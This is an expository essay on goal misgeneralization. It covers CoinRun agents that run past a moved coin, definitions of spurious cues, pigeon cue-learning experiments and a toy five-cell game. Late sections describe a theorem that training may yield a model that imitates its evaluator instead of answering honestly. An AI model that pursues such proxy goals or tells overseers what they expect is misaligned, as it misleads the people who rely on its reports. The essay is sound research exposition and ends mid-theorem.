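# When a feature that always accompanies reward is part of the task and when it is a spurious cue

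## The CoinRun experiment and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts and receives a numerical score called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In many training set-ups, some feature of the surroundings always accompanies the reward. If the two are later separated, the trained program sometimes pursues the feature instead of the reward. Researchers then tend to call the feature a spurious cue, meaning that it accompanied the reward but was not part of the task. It is less clear what justifies this label, since the feature and the reward were never separated during training. The standard example comes from a simple video game called CoinRun.

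### The game and its vocabulary

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well a trained program handles situations it has not met before. CoinRun is a running and jumping game, much simpler than *Sonic the Hedgehog* but similar in style. A character starts at the far left and a coin sits at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. Play stops when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The paper's description of the goal mentions both the coin and its position: to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level".

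The *agent* is the program that controls the character. At every time step it receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character, and picks an action, such as running right or jumping. Its *policy* is the function that takes what the agent observes and returns a probability for each possible action. In CoinRun the policy is a neural network, and training consists of many small changes to the numbers inside that network. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what happens in the game. In CoinRun it gives a fixed positive amount for touching the coin and zero for everything else. This rule affects the agent only through the training algorithm, which makes actions more probable when reward followed them. The agent never receives the rule itself, in words or in code.

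A *level* is one playable landscape with its own layout. A program called the *level generator* builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are 2³² seeds, about four billion, which is more than any training run will use. For each new level, the generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. In every level, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right.

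The levels an agent trains on, with their probabilities, form the *training distribution*. The levels it meets once training is over, again with their probabilities, form the *deployment distribution*. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give these terms an exact form. Write Λ for a distribution over levels and π for a policy. The value of the policy is then its expected total reward,

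V(π; Λ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation runs over the levels drawn from Λ as well as over chance events within a level. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later reward count for a little less. CoinRun experiments commonly set it to 0.999, so that a coin worth 10 counts for about 9.5 if the character reaches it after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500. Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high value under the training distribution. A level that the generator never produces has probability zero and adds nothing to that value, whatever the policy would do there.

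This matters for how one reads the early successes. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and then tested them on new ones. With 100 training levels, an agent with the better of their two main network designs solved 99% of the levels it had practised on and 67% of the new ones. With 16,000 it solved about 98% of both. By the usual measure that agent had learned the game and not merely memorised some levels. But the new levels came from the same generator, and in every one of them the coin lay at the right-hand end. The test could show that the agent coped with unfamiliar platforms and monsters. It could not show whether the agent was heading for the coin. (The same authors also built a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, whose generator scatters several coins at random, so the fixed position was a design choice and no necessity of the genre.)

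### Moving the coin

Four years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents behave when the coin is moved, which the original generator did not allow. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode (one play of a level). The researchers then changed the generator to put the coin at a random place the character could reach, and ran the trained agents on these levels without any training on them.

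The agents still ran, jumped and dodged well, but they generally went straight past the coin to the wall at the end of the level. Only the coin, a death or the time limit stops play, so reaching the wall achieved nothing in these levels. Videos on the website for *Goal Misgeneralization*, a replication described below, show the character reaching the end and staying there until time runs out, with a reward of zero.

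Langosco and colleagues separated this from the more familiar failure in which a program simply falls apart in strange surroundings, which they called a failure of capability generalization. An agent that gets stuck in front of a new kind of obstacle has lost a skill. The CoinRun agent kept its skills and used them to get to the wrong place. They called this *goal misgeneralization*: competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the intended one, after training on correct rewards. The last condition is easy to pass over. The reward function contained no mistake. It paid for the coin in training and it would have paid for the coin in the test. The learned goal, which they described as "move right", is a *proxy goal*, one that earned the same reward in training as the goal the designers had in mind. (Further tests, with a wall the character could pass through and with the agent's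 own estimates of future reward, bore on which proxy it was.)

The researchers also tested how easily a change in the training levels could alter this behaviour. They trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly instead of at the end. For each agent, they measured how often it missed the coin and ran on to the end in the test levels, and separately how often it died or got stuck in ordinary levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and larger shares reduced this further. Since 2% was the smallest share above zero that they tried, the experiment did not establish the minimum needed.

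*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory, averaging over ten training runs. With the coin fixed at the end, the result was the same. The paper then added variety by moving the coin a little in every level, rather than anywhere in a few levels, and tested ranges of different widths. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

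This is in some ways the more surprising of the two findings. An agent in the 2% condition had seen a few coins near the start and in the middle of levels, but Shah and colleagues' agent had seen them only in the last fifth. It still went for coins elsewhere, even though the rule "get the coin if it is in the last fifth, otherwise run to the end" would also have earned full reward in training. Going for the coin was apparently easier to learn once the wall no longer reliably marked the coin's exact position.

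Neither figure generalizes well to other games, as a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues already hinted. They trained an agent to play a mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it too went to the corner when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so it needed much more variation than the CoinRun agent did.

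Three years later, Abdel Sadek and colleagues quantified this in three maze games. They varied the share of *distinguishing levels*, levels in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less than pursuing the intended one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In a game where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that ran to the corner until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy goal was to go to the dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% result for CoinRun stands, but it describes one game under one training recipe, and a similarly small share of varied levels would not have fixed the problem in two of these three mazes.

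### What "it ignores the coin" is measured against

A success rate alone cannot support the usual summary of the experiment, that the agent ignores the coin, because that is a claim about what the agent would have done if the coin had not been there. CoinRun levels stretch from left to right, so an agent heading for the right-hand wall will run into many coins that happen to lie in its path.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent with Langosco and colleagues' method and let it play 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. In preparation for their own agent, which considers two candidate rewards, they compared this result with that of a policy that alternated at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. This policy could not respond to the coin, yet it got the coin in 55.50% of levels.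 The trained agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had half learned the intended goal.

So nearly all of the trained agent's success can be explained without assuming that it pursues coins. The remaining gap of 3.63 percentage points is probably real, since chance accounts for only a few tenths of a point in a sample of 50,000 levels. But the gap could exist even if the trained agent ignores the coin, because the random right-mover does not dodge monsters or lava, and a character that dies early collects fewer coins by accident than one that survives. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent's better survival explained the whole difference, and what they saw of its play was consistent with this. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

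For a cleaner comparison that kept the agent's skill the same, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and ran the same agent again. Its average reward was nearly identical, which is good evidence that it had been hitting coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, counting how often the agent would have hit a coin it could not see. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicted, so the agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin.

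The different groups' figures should not be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues noted that their score was quite different from that of the 2022 experiment. One of the 2022 researchers confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines, but found their scoring reasonable. Langosco and colleagues counted levels in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, whereas Armstrong and colleagues counted levels in which it got the coin, so an agent that died on the way or froze in front of a monster also counted as a miss. The groups agree that very few successes remain once accidental hits are excluded.

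Later work has, if anything, strengthened that reading. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a new agent on ordinary CoinRun, and it also went past the coin when they moved the coin elsewhere. They wanted the agent to ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations, using the spread of its action probabilities as a sign of uncertainty. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin.

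To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper programs to decide, moment by moment, whether the agent or the expert should act. The helper that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other helper received only the agent's internal summary of the image, and it called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It seemed to rely instead on ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, since the internal state might retain a faint trace of the coin that the helper did not learn to use. Such a trace would be consistent with the small effect that Langosco and colleagues measured. Either way, it is fair to say that the agent "ignores" the coin, as long as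 the word is not taken to mean that the agent notices the coin and rejects it.

### Three descriptions of one task

No later study has overturned the CoinRun results, which are several years old. Research has moved on to predicting which goal an agent will pursue in new levels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in more than 100 different ways to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then gave them new pairs of objects to choose between. Conspicuous features drove the choices, with shape generally having more influence than colour, and goals learned early in training persisted through a later stage. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, an agent trained to find a yellow line usually favoured colour over shape, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. What an agent learns from ambiguous training evidently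 depends on its network, its training history and how the objects look.

Findings like these help predict what an agent will do, but they leave open which choice would have been correct. In the original CoinRun levels the coin is at the end, so the task could be described as "collect the coin", "reach the end" or "touch the coin at the end", and the same runs would succeed or fail under each description. If the coin is moved halfway along, "collect the coin" calls for stopping there, "reach the end" calls for running on, and "touch the coin at the end" becomes impossible. Everyone in this literature treats the character that runs on as having gone wrong. Yet the training levels fit all three descriptions equally well, and the original statement of the goal, with its coin "that lies at the end of the level", fits "touch the coin at the end" at least as well as "collect the coin". This leaves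 the question of what makes one of the three descriptions the task.

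## What people mean by a spurious cue

Calling the end of a CoinRun level a spurious cue assumes that the task is not to reach the end. Researchers use "spurious" in several ways, and whether that assumption is justified depends on which meaning is used.

### Associations that are not causal

In statistics, an association between two things is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because some third thing produces both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon. Its phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two vary together, but changing the tide would not brighten the night. Someone who measured the moonlight could still predict the tides fairly well, so a cue can be spurious in this sense and also reliable.

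A common test for a cause is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable by hand and seeing what changes while the rest of the mechanism stays as it is. In CoinRun's original levels, moving the character to the far right makes it touch the coin, and the reward follows, so being at the end does cause reward in these levels. If the coin is removed first, no reward follows. The end brings reward only through the coin, and one discovers this only by changing something that the level generator never changed. "Not causal" is therefore too blunt a description of what, if anything, is wrong with the end of the level.

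Machine-learning researchers often start from the statistical definition and then work with a different one. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduce the term as "correlations that do not imply causation", but their formal definition depends on exceptions in the training data. It concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs such as pictures. In their example, a spurious attribute occurs with more than one label. If most pictures with grass show cows but a few show camels, a classifier that relies on the grass will get those few wrong. The original CoinRun levels contained no such exceptions, since reaching the end meant touching the coin. By this definition, the end becomes spurious only once some training levels have the coin elsewhere. Yet in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough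 to greatly reduce the problem, so the cue does less harm in the training sets that meet the definition.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, has a much wider definition. An attribute a and a label y form a spurious correlation whenever knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label:

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

If the label is "reward" and the attribute A is "touches the coin", the left side is 1 and the right side is the agent's overall success rate, which is lower unless the agent never fails. Taken literally, the formula therefore classifies the coin itself as a spurious cue. It gives sensible results only if A stands for something other than the real content of the input, and someone has to decide whether it does before applying the formula.

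Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) made a similar decision when they built *Spawrious*, a benchmark of about 152,000 artificial photographs of four dog breeds in six kinds of landscape. They call a feature non-causal if it often occurs with a class but neither causes the class to appear nor is caused by it. The landscapes fit this definition because they do not cause a dog to be a particular breed, but the breed does not cause the landscape either. To make the pictures, Lynch and colleagues filled in a template with one blank for the animal and another for the location, and gave the result to an image generator. They took the label from the animal blank, so the breed is the right answer. Had they taken it from the location blank, the same pictures would have trained a landscape classifier, and breed would have been the spurious cue.

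In some versions of this benchmark, one pair of breeds always appears in one pair of landscapes during training and the other breeds in another pair, and the two groups swap landscapes in the test. The swap changes the correlation from 1 to −1, much as if the coin were never at the end of the level in the test. On the hardest of these versions, a small standard network with ordinary training classified 47% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

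Another causal definition uses necessity. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which concerns small classifiers that detect concepts inside a neural network, counts a feature as spuriously correlated if it predicts the concept but is "not causally necessary for it". Going to the end was necessary to get the coin in the original CoinRun levels, but it is unnecessary in levels where the coin lies halfway. Whether the end is a spurious cue under this definition therefore depends on which levels count.

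*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a more practical approach for medical systems. Its checklist recommends that clinical experts flag variables that are implausible causes of an outcome but may occur with it anyway, such as an instrument that surgeons happen to use at one stage of a disease. It then recommends collecting data in which these variables differ among cases with the same outcome. For CoinRun, this would mean noticing that the coin is always at the end and moving it in some levels. Surgical experts can judge plausibility from what they know about the causes of disease, but an expert on video games could not dismiss the end of the level as an implausible source of reward, since the player finishes most levels of *Super Mario Bros.* by reaching a flagpole at the far right.

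### Shortcuts and the intended solution

*Shortcut* is a near-synonym of "spurious cue", but it refers to the rule a program learns, not the feature the rule uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by elimination, using a small experiment in which a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

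Many possible rules for telling the stars from the moons fail immediately. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is useless because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same sort, which is called overfitting. At least three rules work on both sets of pictures. One uses shape, another uses the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and another uses location. A simple network learned the location rule, and when Geirhos and colleagues put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing. They define a shortcut as a rule that does well on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The *intended solution* does well on both.

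CoinRun fits this scheme. The agent that runs to the end passes on Cobbe and colleagues' new levels, which came from the same generator, but fails when the coin moves. But the scheme depends on which systematic differences the testers choose. In the stars and moons example, they could have kept the shapes in their usual corners and blurred the outlines, and then the location rule would have passed and the shape rule failed. They varied the location because they already thought of shape as the answer. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that the network could not possibly have inferred the difference between the intended solution and the shortcut from the training data.

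They also mention that a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, could not have learned the location rule. So a network's design affects whether it takes a shortcut, but the location rule is a shortcut only because of what somebody expected the network to learn.

### Four reasons for objecting to a correlation

Bell and Wang wanted to know which of these ideas researchers use in practice. They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF. They screened a random 200 of these by hand, found 49 relevant, and added 16 more through the bibliographies. Each of them independently noted why each of the 65 papers treated a correlation as bad, and they then compared notes and agreed on a set of categories. With an assistant, they applied the categories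 to the other 513 papers and found 222 more relevant ones, for a total of 287.

Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) used a causal definition. The rest mostly appealed to one or more of four considerations, which Bell and Wang call *pragmatic frames*. The last column of the table applies each frame to CoinRun, assuming the coin stays at the end in every level the agent will ever play.

| Frame | A model should use only correlations that … | Papers | Is the end of the level spurious? |
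|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) | No |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Yes, if the task is to collect the coin |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) | No |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) | Unclear |

If the coin never moves, running to the end works in every new level, so the end of the level is not a spurious cue by the standard of *generalizability*. To call it spurious by that standard, someone has to say that levels with the coin elsewhere matter. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold in. The standard cannot be all possible data, because every correlation fails somewhere and so would be spurious. Even the coin would be a spurious cue, since one can imagine levels in which coins give no reward.

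*Relevance*, by contrast, depends on the task. If the task is to collect the coin, the end of the level is irrelevant, however reliably the coin lies there. But this assumes the task is already defined. Bell and Wang's example is a photograph of an angler holding a tench, from the image collection ImageNet. ImageNet has a label for the fish but not the angler, so only the fish counts as relevant, although the angler is arguably the subject of the photograph. Similarly, if someone described the task in CoinRun as "touch the coin at the end", the end would be relevant too.

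*Harmfulness* hardly applies to CoinRun, because nobody is harmed when a cartoon character runs to a wall. In other settings, a correlation can be stable and still be unacceptable to rely on because doing so causes harm. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups do correlate with abusive text. A filter that relies on this correlation will also remove harmless posts in which people mention their own identity.

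*Human-likeness* has the least clear implications here. A person who saw the coin halfway through a level would probably try it, because coins look like prizes. But if the coin never moves, a person and the trained agent both run right and get it, so an observer could not tell them apart by their play. The objection would have to be that the agent reaches the coin through the wrong mental process, and Bell and Wang point out that researchers would need a much better account of how people do such tasks to make that precise.

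Bell and Wang's search covered machine learning, language processing and computer vision, where most of this work concerns classifiers, and they expect that research on agents may produce further frames. The 4% may understate how many researchers think causally, since someone who calls a feature "not inherently relevant" might well mean that it causes nothing, without using the formal vocabulary. Still, the figures fit the definitions above, which mention causes and then rely on something else.

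### Cues, goals, steps and details

Distinguishing a spurious cue from similar things, such as a proxy goal, removes some of the disagreement. A cue is something the agent can observe in the level, whereas a proxy goal is what the agent pursues. An agent can rely on a spurious cue without having a proxy goal. For example, a player who wants the coin might use the end of the level as a guide to where it is, running right because coins have always been there, but stop for any coin on the way. The trained CoinRun agent ran past coins in plain view, which is why researchers attribute a different goal to it and not just a bad guess about where coins are.

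A *necessary step* can also always accompany reward. If a pit lies between the character and the coin, the character has to jump it, and nobody calls the jump spurious. In the original levels, reaching the end was also a necessary step, but it stopped being one when the coin moved. Necessary steps can become proxy goals. In a game where only opening chests gives reward and each chest requires a key, an agent that kept gathering keys after opening the last chest would be pursuing a step for its own sake.

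An *irrelevant detail*, such as the white pixels in the pictures of stars and moons, does not predict reward at all. The presence of a right-hand wall is also an irrelevant detail, because every CoinRun level has one, including those where the character dies in the first pit. The character being at the wall does predict reward.

### Two pigeons that learned different things

Psychologists who study animal learning often use training with the same structure as CoinRun, but they describe the cues in more neutral terms that leave open which one the animal ought to use. A cue is *relevant* if it helps to predict the outcome. *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) gives the example of a round shape, which helps to tell balls from bricks. Two relevant cues are *redundant* if either would be enough on its own. Gibson and Wasserman (2003), for instance, trained pigeons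 on displays that differed both in which items they contained and in whether the items matched. The pigeons learned about both cues, and the items had more influence when the two conflicted.

The classic experiment is George Reynolds's "Attention in the Pigeon" (1961), which Vila and Monroy describe in *La atención en el pichón después de 50años* (2015). Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck a key, a small panel with pictures projected onto it from behind. For three minutes at a time, the key showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecking it produced food at unpredictable moments, about three minutes apart on average. Then, for three minutes, the key showed a white circle on a green background, and pecking it never produced food. The two periods alternated. A pigeon could do equally well by looking for the triangle, red, or both.

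After six training sessions, Reynolds tested each element separately, without giving food. He showed the triangle and the circle on black, and the red and green backgrounds with no shape. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at red. Both pecked little at the circle or at green. The two birds had learned different rules from the same training. Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one aspect of a signal, where "attend" just means that the aspect controls what the bird does.

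Later experiments cast doubt on part of this. Vila and Monroy list three replications from the 1970s whose results all differed from the original in some respect. In one, researchers measured how quickly birds learned a new task with colour and with shape, and found that the birds had learned about both. So a bird that does not peck at the triangle in a test may still know something about it. Reynolds tested only two birds, so his experiment also gives little evidence of how often pigeons differ like this. It does show that identical training can leave two animals with different responses when the cues are shown separately.

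Vila and Monroy adapted the procedure for people. Four students had to escape from a collapsing on-screen Maya temple by clicking a hidden spot, which was always in the right-angled corner of a triangle and next to a purple symbol. In separate tests, the symbol guided all four more strongly than the corner did. When another experiment varied a physical property of the symbol during training, the corner became the stronger guide. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents changed similarly when the coin lay elsewhere in a few training levels and the wall no longer reliably marked it.

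Nobody says that either of Reynolds's pigeons was wrong. He wanted to find out what controlled their pecking and had no preferred answer. The tests involved no food, so neither bird lost any by its choice. During training, food depended on the bird's pecks and on a timer that ran while the triangle and the red were both showing, so there was no more reason to say the food was for pecking at the triangle than for pecking at the red.

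In another experiment, Reynolds added a side lamp. Pecking at the triangle was rewarded when the lamp was green, and pecking at red was rewarded when it was yellow. A bird that pecked at a circle on red under the green lamp was now making a mistake, because it got no reward. When the learners are people, a word can indicate which feature matters, as the lamp did for the birds. The slides *Redundant Relevant Cues* describe an experiment in which the examples of a category were balloons that were all yellow and had all been stretched. One group knew the category as "alpha" and another as "inflate", and the researchers expected the "inflate" group to concentrate on the stretching. The CoinRun agent didn't have this kind of hint, because it never learned the name of its game.

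Animal researchers do speak of mistakes when they intended the animal to learn a particular cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the researchers controlled for smell. The story rests on one scientist's recollection. Colour and smell were redundant relevant cues for the rats, just as triangle and red were for the pigeons. Yet Geirhos and colleagues call this "unintended cue learning" and say the rats "had tricked the researchers", who were interested in colour vision.

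### Intent, later levels and causes

If the CoinRun agent is more like the rats than the pigeons, the reason must be something besides the training levels. The definitions suggest three standards: what the designer wanted (the intended solution and the relevance frame), which levels the agent encounters later (generalizability), and what causes the reward (the statistical definition). None of these favours the triangle over red for Reynolds's two pigeons. All of them seem to favour the coin in CoinRun, because the designers wanted the agent to collect it, researchers later moved it, and the program gives reward for touching it.

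However, the standards can disagree. A designer might want an agent that can cross a level from left to right, and put a coin at the far end only to give the program something to check. The reward would come from touching the coin, but the designer would want the agent to reach the end. If the coin stayed at the end in every later level, those levels would give no reason to prefer either description.

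## Why training levels that always agree cannot settle the goal

A little arithmetic on a game much smaller than CoinRun shows how training levels can fit two descriptions of a task equally well.

### Five cells in a row

An agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and makes four moves, each one cell left or right. (At either end, a move outward leaves it in place.) A coin lies in cell 5, and the reward function gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent touches the coin. An agent that always moves right reaches the coin on its second move. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full and a reward on the second is multiplied by 0.9, so this policy has a value of 0.9. No policy can do better, since the coin is two moves away.

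A second reward function could pay 1 the first time the agent enters cell 5, regardless of where the coin is. Under both rules, always moving right earns 0.9 and always moving left earns nothing. An agent that steps left once and then turns round reaches cell 5 on its fourth move and earns 0.9³, about 0.73, under either rule. While the coin stays in cell 5, the two reward functions pay the same amount at the same moment for every possible sequence of moves, and these payments are all that the training algorithm receives from the reward function. Training once with each rule from the same random seed would therefore produce two agents with identical network weights.

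The two rules come apart once the coin moves to cell 1:

| Coin in | Policy | Value if the coin pays | Value if cell 5 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 5 | always right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| cell 5 | always left | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | always right | 0 | 0.9 |
| cell 1 | always left | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose that the coin pays, and that a fraction a of the training levels have the coin in cell 1 while the rest have it in cell 5. Always moving right then has an average value of

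(1 − a) × 0.9 + a × 0 = 0.9 − 0.9a,

whereas an agent that goes wherever the coin is earns 0.9 in every level. The difference, 0.9a, is the *regret* of always moving right: the reward it falls short of, compared with the best policy for the same levels. If 2% of the levels have the coin in cell 1, the regret is 0.018. If one level in 100,000 does, it is 0.000009, and training may well miss so small a difference, a possibility on which Abdel Sadek and colleagues have proved theorems. At a = 0 the regret is exactly zero. More levels, longer training or a better method of finding high reward would make no difference, because there is no higher reward to find.

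### Distinguishing levels and ambiguous objectives

For the general case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the policies that are best for each goal. Write R for the intended goal, R̃ for the proxy goal and θ for a level. The level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

argmax V(π; θ) under R̃ ⊆ argmax V(π; θ) under R.

A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin C. With the coin in cell 1, a policy that is best for reaching cell 5 loses the full 0.9, so the level is distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

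The definition treats the intended goal and the proxy differently, so whether a level with the coin in cell 4 is distinguishing depends on which goal is intended. If the coin is the intended goal and cell 5 is the proxy, the level is non-distinguishing even though the coin is not at the end, because an agent heading for cell 5 picks up the coin on its first move, as early as any policy could. If cell 5 is the intended goal and the coin is the proxy, the level is distinguishing, because an agent that takes the coin and turns back earns full reward for the coin and none for cell 5. Moving the coin therefore does not always discourage running right. The coin has to be somewhere that an agent running right will miss, and many random positions in a CoinRun level do not meet that condition.

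Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the share of distinguishing levels in ordinary training was zero in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. They also studied training methods that find levels with high regret and train on them more often. A method that can only replay levels from the generator cannot correct the right-runner when that share is zero, because the right-runner has no regret in any of those levels. But one of their methods also edits levels at random. When the edits could move the cheese away from the corner of the maze, they supplied the distinguishing levels that the original generator never produced, and this method prevented the mouse from learning to run to the corner.

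Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a stricter notion of agreement in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its trainers cannot check. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies under every training distribution. The five-cell game is ambiguous as long as the coin is always in cell 5. It is no longer ambiguous if some levels have the coin in cell 4, because turning back after taking the coin is then best for one objective but not the other.

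Their lemma concerns an ambiguous environment in which the second objective *substantially diverges* from the first, meaning that in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for the second objective does very poorly on the first. If a training procedure may produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, then it may produce one that pursues the second objective outside training. The proof only requires an example of such an agent. In the five-cell game, one example is an agent that goes to cell 5 in every level. This is also the best way to get the coin in all the training levels, so the agent earns full reward there, and the procedure may produce it. If the coin is in cell 1 instead, the agent gets no reward for coins.

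The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" in the title might suggest, because it shows that training could produce the wrong agent but not how likely this is. It also depends heavily on the premise that training is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well. Friedl and colleagues' definition of indifference includes the condition that, for all the developers know, either agent might result. Real training algorithms are more likely to produce some of these agents than others, and developers can sometimes find out which. The lemma does establish that only something other than the reward in the training levels can determine which agent results, such as the network's design, its initial state or the way the algorithm adjusts it.

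The lemma also holds with the objectives swapped. If the designers had wanted the agent in cell 5, the agent that went left after the coin would be the one pursuing the wrong objective. Friedl and colleagues call one of the two "the training objective" at the outset, and they assume that label in the mathematics rather than derive it.

Langosco and colleagues note that researchers who try to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour have a similar problem. Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best. Other differences are more serious because they would change the best policy in situations that nobody has observed yet. The difference between rewarding the coin and rewarding cell 5 is one of these.

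### When nobody can supply a distinguishing case

The main theorem in Friedl and colleagues' paper applies the lemma to an agent that answers questions. An evaluator checks each answer and rewards it if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. In one example, the agent judges whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer provides the feedback. If the engineer is right about all the code used in training, the agent could earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer will think. The two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

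Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. By the theorem, indifferent training may then produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest agent. As in CoinRun, the ambiguity remains even though all the feedback during training is correct.

The theorem adds a case in which the usual remedy is not available. The designers of a video game can move the coin in some levels. Here, the distinguishing cases are the ones that the evaluator gets wrong, so including them in training would mean rewarding the wrong answer. In a companion result, Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every agent that does as well as possible in training will imitate the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Adding such cases would therefore make this failure certain, when it was previously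 only possible.

A better-informed evaluator can remove some of the ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. After that, astronomers could check a claim about its position by looking. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that evaluators will ever be able to check every fact of interest this way.

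### Whether simplicity breaks the tie

When two rules fit the same data, people usually prefer the simpler one. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle that makes this preference hard to justify. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) presents it using the word "grue", defined as green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald that has looked green so far has also been grue. The evidence therefore fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours after that date.

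"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", so for them green would be the colour with an arbitrary date in its definition.

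Aaronson and colleagues give a machine-learning version. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and in all the training photographs the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network might learn the intended rule, or it might learn to give the right answer when that pixel is red and the wrong answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the second is hardly more difficult to represent. Practitioners do not expect networks to learn the second rule, but standard learning theory gives no reason to rule it out, because the theory assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples.

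An agent in CoinRun could also learn a grue-like rule, such as collecting the coin when it lies at the end of a level and avoiding it anywhere else. This rule would earn full reward in every original level.

Aaronson and colleagues set such rules aside on grounds of *sparsity*, a preference for rules that use few features. Suppose two features describe each gem: its kind (emerald or sapphire) and the time. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the kind. The grue rule also needs the time, so it is less sparse.

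Their theorem shows when sparse rules can be trusted on new data. Let f be the true rule and h a learned rule, each using at most k of the n available features, and let A be the set of features used by either. Write D for the training distribution and D′ for the test distribution. With enough training examples, a number that grows roughly in proportion to k log n, it is very likely that every h that fits them all will also agree with f on nearly all test examples, provided that

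D′ and D are the same on A.

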